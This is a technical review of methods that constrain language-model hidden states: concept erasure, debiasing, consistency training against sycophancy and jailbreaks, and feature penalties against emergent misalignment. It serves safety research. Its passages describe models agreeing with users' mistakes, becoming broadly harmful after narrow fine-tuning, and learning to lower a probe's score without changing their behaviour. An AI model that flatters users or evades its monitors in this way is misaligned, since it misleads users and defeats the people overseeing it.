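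Removing information about broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from BERT's hidden states lowered its accuracy at predicting words it could see in the input from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. When the words were hidden, accuracy fell most on grammatical words. It fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT's prediction changed from "and" to "rotate" or from "of" to "say".

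A probe could also identify where phrases began with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet removing this information did not lower word accuracy. BERT's output step apparently did not use it, at least in linear form, although earlier layers may have.

The conclusions depend heavily on how precisely the method removes a property. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments with visible words. INLP removed 240 to 779 directions (some overlapping) from BERT's 768-dimensional states, while LEACE removed 12 to 45. The table shows word accuracy, which was 94.1% before removal.

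| Removed property | INLP | Same number of random directions | LEACE | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

For the first two properties, random deletion reduced accuracy more than INLP did, so the INLP results give no evidence that BERT used these properties. LEACE always reduced accuracy more than random deletion did, which is evidence that BERT used them. But the effects were much smaller than with INLP. Removing broad parts of speech lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points with LEACE, compared with 21 with INLP in the same study and 32 with INLP in the original one.

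A small effect from linearly erasing a property is weak evidence that a model doesn't use it, because nonlinear traces of the property remain. Elazar and colleagues observed that later layers could restore the erased information. When they removed part-of-speech information at one of BERT's first seven layers, probes for it at later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy.

Several recent studies of newer models tested removal only with probes. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) removed a signal of answer correctness from five models. In Mistral-7B, deleting the single direction RLACE learned reduced a probe's AUC from 0.918 to 0.498, while 32 rounds of INLP left it at 0.72. This shows that the direction was necessary for detecting correctness, but the test did not measure whether the model's answers changed. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* also generated no responses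 after applying LEACE and INLP, and it cautions that lower probe accuracy does not mean the information is gone.

### Debiased representations and biased predictions

Erasure can reduce bias in predictions, but how much depends on the classifier applied to the erased states. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's hidden states for biographies, and a classifier used the erased states to predict each person's profession from 28 options. For each profession, they calculated the difference between the shares of women and men whom the classifier identified correctly. They measured bias as the root mean square of these differences.

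| Classifier | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier, original states | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| Original classifier, erased states | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| Retrained classifier, erased states | 78.1% | 0.158 |

The last two rows use the same states and have the same guarantee about linear probes, but retraining restored about two thirds of the bias that erasure had removed.

Part of the problem is that the guarantee applies to the whole population, while this measure compares women and men within each profession. Suppose 80% of the women are nurses and 20% are surgeons, with the shares reversed for men. Suppose also that the average state is N for both female and male nurses, and S for both female and male surgeons. The overall averages are then 0.8N + 0.2S for women and 0.2N + 0.8S for men, a difference of 0.6(N − S). Linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero, so N must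 equal S, and no linear probe can then distinguish nurses from surgeons.

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that this conflict arises in any two-class task statistically associated with the erased attribute. Erasure over the whole population must either remove the linear signal for the task or leave the attribute linearly readable within some task class. In all four general-purpose image models they tested, attributes remained detectable within task classes after LEACE. Their alternative, which equalises the averages within each class, recovered most of the diagnostic performance lost under LEACE on chest X-rays. *Null It Out* had anticipated the problem, and its fairness experiments trained each INLP probe on people from a single profession.

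Nonlinear traces of a concept can also affect predictions. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that, after LEACE was applied to vectors representing tweets, classifiers could still predict the author's race with 84.5% accuracy, compared with 88.0% before. The gap between racial groups in the predictions for another task fell only from 0.26 to 0.17. FaRM, a method that also removes nonlinear information, reduced the accuracy of race prediction to 53.7% and the gap to 0.06, but lowered accuracy on the other task by about two percentage points.

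*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2025) describes the older evidence on whether debiased representations lead to fairer decisions as mixed. Many of the early negative results came from static word vectors. The paper's method made decisions fairer in most tests with Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3, but it trains directly on the probabilities of answers such as "women" and "men", so it doesn't test whether a constraint on hidden states carries over to output probabilities.

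The most direct test on more recent models had a positive result. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked four Gemma and Mistral models with 12 to 27 billion parameters whether to interview job applicants, using real CVs with names changed to suggest different races and genders. Instructions not to discriminate worked in simple prompts, but bias returned when the prompts described a real company. In Mistral Small, the difference in interview rates between Black and White candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, in favour of Black candidates.

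Karvonen and Marks then changed the hidden states at every layer and token position:

h′ = h − (u · h − b)u

The unit vector u is a direction for race or gender, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along it. After the edit, every state has the value b along u. The differences in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points in all tests and usually below 1. The directions came from artificial examples with explicit demographic cues, but the edit also worked when only a college affiliation suggested the applicant's race. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. Setting the component along u to zero instead of b made the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

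This edit does not guarantee linear guardedness. To compute u, Karvonen and Marks divide each coordinate of the mean difference by its standard deviation, so u is generally not parallel to the mean difference, and the averages can still differ in other directions after the edit. The edit still reduced bias in the decisions, whereas the retrained profession classifier remained biased despite LEACE's guarantee. How well such edits work may also depend on the model and the prompts. Karvonen and Marks cite a study by Nguyen and Tan in which erasing a race subspace from two smaller models reduced bias by only about half and generalised poorly to other prompt formats.

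### The case for erasure

LEACE guarantees equal class averages on the data used to fit it, which is close to what users need in some applications. Search systems, for example, often compare document vectors directly, without passing them through further layers. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used LEACE to remove from such vectors information about which language each Swiss court summary was written in. This made it easier to find the summary of the same case in another language, except in one test where the search was already perfect.

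In a language model, later layers can restore a concept that was erased at an earlier one. Belrose and colleagues address this with "concept scrubbing", which applies LEACE to the input of every layer. They fit the erasures in order, so that each one acts on states that the earlier erasures have already changed. INLP removes so many directions that using it at several layers makes a model produce gibberish.

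They removed part-of-speech information from the hidden states of LLaMA and Pythia models and measured the loss in bits per byte of text. The last column gives the loss of a predictor that uses only the frequency of each token.

| Model | No erasure | Random erasure | LEACE | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
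| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Erasing random subspaces of the same dimension hardly affected the loss, so Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on linearly readable part-of-speech information. But after the part-of-speech erasure, Pythia 12B predicted worse than token frequencies alone, which should not happen if the model had lost only this information. The erasure probably also disrupted other computations, perhaps because later layers received states unlike those in training. A cruder erasure method raised the loss further, to 3.24 in LLaMA 7B and 4.69 in Pythia 12B.

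Scrubbing every layer still leaves nonlinear information in the states. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear probe without destroying other information, unless someone knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, a state could contain the concept in encrypted form. They also suggest using scrubbing during training, but warn that a model might then learn to encode the concept nonlinearly.

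## Training objectives placed on hidden states

Unlike steering and erasure, a training penalty on hidden states changes the model's weights. All prompts and positions share these weights, so the penalty can change outputs even at prompts and positions where it was not applied. An improvement after training therefore does not by itself show that the constraint carried over to the output.

### Matching hidden states or matching answers

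Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the closest controlled comparison between a loss on hidden states and a loss on outputs. Both losses compare a plain prompt with the same prompt plus misleading text, and training aims to make the model respond to the altered prompt as it already responds to the plain one. In the experiments on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistakes, the added text says that the user favours a wrong answer. In the experiments on jailbreaks, the added text is designed to make the model comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse.

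Output consistency training starts with the original model's answer y to the plain prompt. It then trains the model to give that answer to the altered prompt:

output loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | altered prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Activation consistency training uses no answers, only the penalty introduced earlier on the distance between the hidden states h on the altered prompt and the original model's states r on the plain one:

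activation loss = average over layers k and positions t of ‖hₖₜ − rₖₜ‖²

The loss covers only the tokens shared at the end because training was unstable when it covered all positions.

Irpan and colleagues first used activation patching to test whether matching the hidden states would help. In Gemma 2 2B, they overwrote the misleading prompt's hidden states at all layers with those from the plain prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer on 86% of general-knowledge questions, compared with 49% without patching. Patching only layer 20 gave 65%. They attribute the 14% of failures with all layers patched to factual mistakes or to the unpatched response tokens attending to the misleading text.

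Activation consistency training raised the rate at which the same model avoided the wrong answer to 64%, less than half the improvement from full patching. Even a loss of zero would guarantee little about a long answer. The method trains only the attention weights, so the unembedding stays the same, and a perfect match between hidden states at the last prompt token would make the probabilities of the first response token match too. But later response tokens can still attend to the misleading text, whose hidden states the loss does not constrain.

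The two kinds of training reduced sycophancy about equally well across four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Activation training often reduced it slightly more, while output training did slightly better on the same questions without misleading suggestions. On jailbreaks, they differed greatly. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged over two test sets for each column:

| Training | Successful attacks | Harmless requests answered |
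|---|---|---|
| Activation consistency | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Output consistency | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

The harmless requests were chosen to look harmful, so the refusal rates would be lower in ordinary use. The test included only 191 of these requests, and the confidence intervals for the two methods overlap slightly. Some other settings for output training gave smaller safety gains but fewer unnecessary refusals, so the table partly reflects the tradeoff Irpan and colleagues chose.

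They also tracked both losses while training Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy. Activation training barely lowered the output loss, and output training increased the distance between the hidden states on the two prompts, yet both made the model less sycophantic. This is possible because the output loss depends on every word of the original answer, while the sycophancy test depends only on which option the model chooses. Activation training could change the choice without making the original wording much more likely. Output training could produce the same answers even though the hidden states were further apart.

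The output loss works better against jailbreaks, but this may not be because it acts on outputs, since the two losses also cover different tokens. The activation loss covers only prompt tokens, and the output loss covers only response tokens. Irpan and colleagues speculate that activation training makes the model recognise fewer unsafe prompts but also raise fewer false alarms. They did not test this, or whether applying the activation loss to response tokens would close the gap.

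Both methods also assume that the model behaves well on the plain prompt. Irpan and colleagues selected jailbreak examples where the original model refused the plain request. Without such a filter, either loss could spread bad behaviour to more prompts, the risk named in the title of *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026). The paper multiplies the activation loss by 10⁻⁴ because hidden states can reach magnitudes above 100. Squared distance gives the most weight to the layers and coordinates with the largest values, which may not matter most for the answer.

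### Other consistency losses

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) added two losses on other internal quantities. One uses cosine distance to compare the activations inside each feed-forward network on the two prompts. The other compares each attention head's attention weights.

Output training's large advantage on jailbreaks in Gemini is not a general rule. Averaged over five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, the attention loss reduced jailbreaks the most, although its lead over the original activation loss was within the margin of error. Both new losses also beat output training by a wide margin on a held-out sycophancy test.

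Hidden-state losses did worst on a behaviour that develops over a conversation. Gemma 3 27B's answers tend to sound more and more distressed when a user keeps rejecting its work. Output training almost eliminated this over 20 turns, while all three hidden-state losses made it worse than before training. For one class of attack, the hidden-state losses gave almost no training signal, but output training reduced the attack's added effect to zero.

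In another test, prompts led the model to take on someone else's identity. Output training and the feed-forward loss both stopped this, but the feed-forward loss also made the model's answers less aligned when the identity was harmless. A loss can therefore produce the intended change and still damage behaviour it was not meant to affect.

Gautam and colleagues found that the three hidden-state losses act through a shared linear pathway in the residual stream, whereas output training learns a different direction in that stream. This fits the finding that training on either of the original two losses barely lowers the other, but it does not explain why hidden-state training made the distressed answers worse.

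### Aligning correct solutions

Hidden-state losses can also pull together the model's own successful attempts at a task. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Makes Might*, did this during reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. For each problem, the model writes ten solutions, and a checker rewards those with the correct answer. Their method, Hidden-Align, takes the last-layer hidden state of each correct solution just before the marker that introduces the final answer. It adds this loss to the usual reinforcement learning loss, with a weight of 0.001:

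alignment loss = 1 − average cosine similarity between pairs of correct solutions

Compared with reinforcement learning alone, average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.4% to 41.2% in Qwen3-1.7B, from 52.0% to 58.2% in the 4-billion-parameter model and from 60.3% to 65.7% in the 14-billion-parameter model. In the 4-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues also tried aligning the logits at the same token, again with a weight of 0.001. The table shows accuracy on the four competition tests they used for this comparison.

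| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2026 | AMC 2024 | HMMT 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 48.1% | 40.3% | 58.8% | 19.8% | 41.7% |
| Reward and aligned logits | 46.7% | 45.4% | 58.5% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Reward and aligned hidden states | 59.2% | 50.3% | 62.2% | 27.1% | 49.7% |

A hidden-state loss succeeds here where an output loss fails, but this may not be a true reversal of the jailbreak result, because cosine similarity between logits is a poor measure of whether two outputs agree. For example, the logits (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding 10 to every logit raises the cosine to 0.995 but doesn't change the softmax probabilities.

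Both losses are also losses on the same vector. If z and z′ are two normalised states, the dot product of their logits is

(Wz) · (Wz′) = z · (WᵀW)z′

Aligning logits weights each singular direction of the unembedding by its squared singular value. This loss therefore gives little weight to directions with small singular values, even though they can matter a great deal for the prediction. A loss based on KL divergence would have been a better test of output alignment.

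The logit loss might also need a different weight, which Wang and colleagues did not tune separately. The hidden-state loss gave an average of only 43.8% with a weight of 0.0005 and 40.4% with 0.005. They also do not report how much results varied across repeated training runs. A loss that pushed all solutions apart raised the average to 45.3%, although by their explanation it should have been harmful. Differences of a few points are therefore weak evidence, but the gain from aligning correct solutions is larger and appears at all three model sizes.

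The loss can improve the answers only by changing the shared weights. Because RMSNorm removes length, a perfect alignment score would make the next-token probabilities equal across the correct solutions, but the next token is the answer marker, not the answer. Later positions in an ordinary transformer attend to states from earlier layers, not to the output of the last layer, so the constraint cannot directly determine the answer tokens.

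Wang and colleagues propose that training extracts what different correct solutions have in common and makes the decision depend less on the path that led to it. On one geometry problem, the number of correct attempts rose from 11 to 26 out of 32. This increase is consistent with their explanation, but many other improvements in reasoning could also explain it.

### Aligning languages

A similar idea motivates cross-lingual alignment. If sentences with the same meaning have similar hidden states in German and English, a model that learns a task in English might perform it better in German. Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) tested this in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* with XLM-R, a multilingual model with 270 million parameters. XLM-R is an encoder that reads a whole text at once and does not predict the next token, so its outputs here are the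 labels it assigns in each task.

The researchers trained separate copies of XLM-R on four language pairs: German–English, English–Kazakh, Japanese–Kazakh and Korean–Kazakh. A sentence loss pulled translations together and pushed unrelated sentences apart, and a token loss did something similar for words. A third loss continued XLM-R's original training, in which it predicts missing words. The researchers tried all seven combinations of these losses, then trained each resulting model on an English task and tested it in nine other languages.

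Alignment usually brought the languages closer at the eighth of the model's twelve layers, but this did not reliably improve the results. For sentence classification, the effect depended strongly on whether the English training changed the encoder or only fitted a linear layer on top of it:

| Alignment loss | Change when training the whole model | Change when training only the linear layer |
|---|---|---|
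| Sentence loss only | −1 to 0 points | +10 to +15 points |
| Token loss only | −4 to −2 points | −20 to −6 points |

The unaligned model had an accuracy of 88% when the whole model was trained and 72% when only a linear layer was trained. The best aligned model with a frozen encoder reached about 87%. Alignment made the hidden states more useful to a linear classifier, but training the whole model on the task achieved similar accuracy without it.

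Part-of-speech tagging showed a different pattern. With a frozen encoder, training on missing-word prediction without any alignment loss raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points. The sentence and token alignment losses without missing-word prediction changed accuracy by between −9 and +4 points. Some of the gains in the combined runs may come from extra training on word prediction rather than from more similar representations across languages.

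Veitsman and colleagues suggest that alignment and task training move the weights in different directions. They measured the cosine between the gradients of the two losses. It was higher for sentence classification than for part-of-speech tagging, where it was often close to zero or negative. The better results with frozen encoders are consistent with this explanation, but freezing the encoder also removes most of the model's capacity to learn the task, so it does not isolate the effect of conflicting gradients.

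### Constraining paths through hidden space

Some losses constrain how hidden states change from one token to the next. Nguyen, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *ControlJEPA*, draw a straight line between the last-layer states at the start and end of a passage. Let v be the vector from one end to the other, and eₜ the part of the state's displacement at token t that is perpendicular to the line. They measure the relative deviation as

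Vₜ = ‖eₜ‖² / ‖v‖²

and penalise violations of

Vₜ₊₁ ≤ γVₜ + τ

where γ is between 0 and 1. If this holds at every step, V never exceeds τ/(1 − γ), so the states stay inside a tube around the line. With γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.01, for example, no state could be further from the line than 32% of the line's length.

They added this penalty to ordinary next-token training and tested it on six benchmarks with models from six families, the largest with 8 billion parameters. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points higher than with standard fine-tuning on both school mathematics problems and factual questions. The hidden states also followed smoother paths when the model generated text without the penalty.

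The next-token loss curves with and without the penalty overlapped during training, so the gain in accuracy came without a visible improvement in the average probability of the training text. This can happen because the loss averages over all tokens, each predicted from correct preceding text, whereas a single wrong token can ruin a generated answer. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the gain to reduced drift in the hidden states. Testing that would require changing the drift separately from the other effects of training.

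Too much constraint is harmful, and here the mathematics links the hidden states directly to the output. Suppose all the states in a passage lay exactly on the line and entered the unembedding without further normalisation. Their logits would be

Wh₀ + aₜWv

where h₀ is the first state and aₜ is a single number for each token. The model could then vary its predictions along only one curve, whatever the passage required. Nguyen and colleagues prove a similar limit for states close to the line, provided the unembedding does not grow to compensate. In one experiment, accuracy was 86.8% with γ = 0.95 but 28.7% with the stricter value of 0.8.

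Lengthening the line also reduces the relative deviation V, even if the states stay equally far from it. At γ = 0.95, the line grew much longer during training. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the division by ‖v‖², training instead shrank the differences between states, and accuracy fell to 6.3%. Making all the states in a passage identical minimises the unnormalised penalty.

### Supervising intermediate results

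In *ORION*, Gokul and Meher (2026) used a stronger training signal. They trained small transformers to predict the effect of a sequence of folds on a sheet of paper or of shifts on a grid. A simulator supplied the exact state of the sheet or grid after every operation, and extra output networks were trained to predict that state from the model's hidden states. The training sequences had one to four operations, and the test sequences had five to eight.

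They also compared two ways of telling the model where each token is. Absolute encoding gives every position its own vector, while rotary encoding makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. To see how the last-layer states moved, they projected them onto two dimensions and measured the average step in units of the spread of states on familiar problems. The folding results separate the effects clearly:

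| Training | Average step | Accuracy on 5–8 folds |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute encoding | 1.18 | 2.1% |
| Absolute encoding and state supervision | 0.45 | 2.6% |
| Rotary encoding | 1.36 | 65.1% |
| Rotary encoding and state supervision | 0.44 | 66.7% |

With absolute encoding, state supervision made the paths much smoother, but accuracy hardly changed because the states no longer contained the right information. The extra networks' accuracy in reading the answer from the hidden state fell sharply at the first unseen depth. For folding, it was 4%, compared with 63% with rotary encoding.

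Almost all the improvement in answer accuracy came from rotary encoding. Adding state supervision gained another 1.6 points on folding and 2.4 on grids. The gain was larger in a separate test with a wider model, where accuracy rose from 54.6% to 62.8% and the supervised model did better in all five training runs.

Gokul and Meher's control experiments do not support their conclusion that the exact format of the supervised states matters. The controls, which used random, shuffled or recoded targets, all had absolute position encoding, while the model they were compared with had rotary encoding. When the encoding was the same, the supervised model did no better than the controls on problems with both more operations and larger sheets or grids.

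Other tests went against the original explanation. Supervision was expected to put the calculation into a smaller, separate subspace, but by most measures the states used more dimensions. A probe identified eight directions containing the supervised information. Removing them from the last layer did not change accuracy, and removing eight random directions made almost no difference. Editing the states towards those of another problem did not produce that problem's answer in any of 200 attempts, although the editing method may have been inadequate. The extra networks could read the information without the answer depending on those directions.

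### Penalties on a concept

A penalty can also target a concept that a probe detects. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe on the hidden states of a reward model, a model that scores another model's answers. They then subtracted the probe's sycophancy score from the reward:

new reward = reward − λ × sycophancy score

A separate model wrote up to 32 comments on each poem, and the one with the highest reward was selected. The sycophancy measure compared how often the comments became more positive when the user liked the poem with how often they did when the user disliked it. Across 300 poems, choosing from more comments increased sycophancy under the original reward and reduced it under the new one.

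This is a favourable setting for a probe. The reward model's weights stayed fixed, so its hidden states depended only on the text of the prompt and the comment. The writer could lower the probe's score only by producing different text. Papadatos and Freedman also selected among existing answers rather than training the writer. A model trained against a probe on its own hidden states can learn to lower the probe's score without changing its behaviour.

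In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) trained a model with a penalty on its own hidden states. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly on unrelated prompts. For example, they wanted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to learn to give incorrect financial advice without becoming harmful in other ways. This is unusually difficult because the ordinary training loss rewards some of the same behaviour that the penalty is meant to contain.

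They first looked for features in a sparse autoencoder whose activity changed when the model became misaligned. They kept those that could cause misalignment in the original model when strengthened and reduce it in the misaligned model when reversed. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty at each token is

max(0, s − s₀)²

where s is the feature's activity in the model being trained and s₀ its activity in the original model. The penalty is zero if the feature stays the same or falls. This selection uses a causal test, whereas a probe needs only a correlation.

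Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that a strong penalty on a few well-chosen hidden features reduced misalignment on unrelated prompts by an average of 93% across six kinds of training data. Incoherent answers increased by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by 4.1% in relative terms. They report a better trade-off than with a KL penalty towards the original model's outputs. Constraining a few hidden features can therefore affect the intended outputs more selectively than a general constraint on outputs.

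### Removing or adding a concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes a concept's directions from the hidden states during training to make the model learn the task without using the concept. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests such an intervention on emergent misalignment. Removing the relevant subspace at every step prevented broad misalignment, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension left the rate of broad misalignment at 27.5%.

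The subspace overlapped with a direction associated with the model's usual role as an assistant, so removing the subspace might have disrupted that role more generally. The study therefore repeated the experiment after taking this direction out of the subspace, and misalignment was still 0.0%. Adding the subspace to the untouched model's states also produced misalignment, and larger additions produced more. Together, these tests are fairly strong evidence that the subspace influences the behaviour.

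The same projection had no effect when applied to the weight gradients instead of the hidden states, possibly because the original model already represents the persona and can learn to use it more without writing anything new in those directions. Restricting how the weights change evidently differs from restricting which states the model can use while it learns.

Preventative steering takes the opposite approach and adds an unwanted trait during training. Chen and colleagues proposed it in 2025 in their work on persona vectors, which are directions associated with character traits. As *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) describes the procedure, researchers subtract the mean hidden state of neutral answers from that of answers showing the trait, then add α times the resulting vector at one layer throughout fine-tuning. The vector stays fixed while the weights change, and the developer removes it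 when training ends.

A one-number model shows why adding a vector for a bad trait during training might keep a language model from learning that trait. Suppose fitting the training data requires a trait level of 1, with the added vector supplying α and the weights supplying u. Training then gives u = 1 − α, which is the trait level that remains when the vector is removed. With α = 1, the weights learn none of the trait. In a real language model, the trait is not a single number, and the weights may learn it through other layers or directions.

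The appropriate strength, α, has to be found by experiment. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) tried α = 1 and α = 5 and found that 5 worked better in its setting. To detect effects beyond the chosen trait, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) varies α from 0 to 3 and measures the trait, general knowledge, and compliance with harmful requests. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary fine-tuning, so comparing the other runs with it separates the effect of steering from that of the training data.

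### Coverage, competing losses and compensation

These methods differ in which states they constrain, what else the training rewards, and how far researchers have tested the proposed explanations.

| Method | Constrained states | Output loss in the same training | Test of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation consistency | All layers, shared tokens at the end of the prompt | None | Patching shows that the states affect sycophancy; the cause of the jailbreak gap is untested |
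| Hidden-Align | Last layer, one token | Reward for correct answers | Variations show where the loss helps, but not why |
| Cross-lingual alignment | Word and sentence vectors | Predicting missing words, in half of the alignment runs | Conflicting gradients measured, but not changed separately |
| ControlJEPA | Last layer, tokens within a passage | Next-token loss | Varying the strictness shows that too much constraint is harmful |
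| ORION | A state for each operation | Next-token loss | Tests contradict the proposed separate subspace |
| BLOCK-EM | Selected features at one layer | Next-token loss on the narrow task | Steering supports the choice of features |

Patching all layers reduced sycophancy more than patching one. In Gemma 2 2B, activation training avoided the wrong answer 64% of the time when it could update every layer and 60% when it could update only the second half. This makes sense if the misleading text can influence the answer by several routes. Hidden-Align, by contrast, averaged 49.7% with its loss at the last layer and 43% to 44% with it at layer 16, 24, 28 or 32 of 36. The number of layers is therefore a poor guide to results unless one also considers what the loss is supposed to change.

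The position of the Hidden-Align loss also matters. Moving it to the answer itself gave 43.0%, and moving it to the end of the solution gave 41.0%. Wang and colleagues argue that the states inside the answer are already too similar for the model to learn much from aligning them. This is plausible for the answer tokens, where similarity exceeds 0.9, but the researchers did not vary similarity while keeping the position the same.

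Adding an output loss does not ensure that the hidden-state loss contributes anything. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini with consistency losses on both outputs and activations, the result was almost the same as with the output loss alone. They suspect that the output gradients were much larger than the activation gradients, but they did not test other weightings of the two losses. In ORION, the model was trained with a loss on its answers throughout, but state supervision without rotary encoding did not help on longer problems. The output loss covered only short problems, so it did not directly train the model to use the supervised states correctly on longer ones.

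Later layers can compensate for a constraint on an earlier one, and an output loss can train them to do so. In BLOCK-EM, the ordinary loss keeps rewarding bad advice while the penalty blocks some of the features involved, so training can lower both losses if the model learns to produce the same behaviour in another way. Activation consistency training does not reward the model for recovering the influence of the misleading text.

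Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that misalignment returned despite the penalty when they continued training for much longer. They used activation patching to locate where the behaviour came back. The evidence was consistent with the model using other features or layers in place of the blocked ones. Changes to the method only partly restored the protection. If the constraint is on the last layer, no later layer can compensate at that position, but training can still change the unembedding or the states at positions the loss does not cover.
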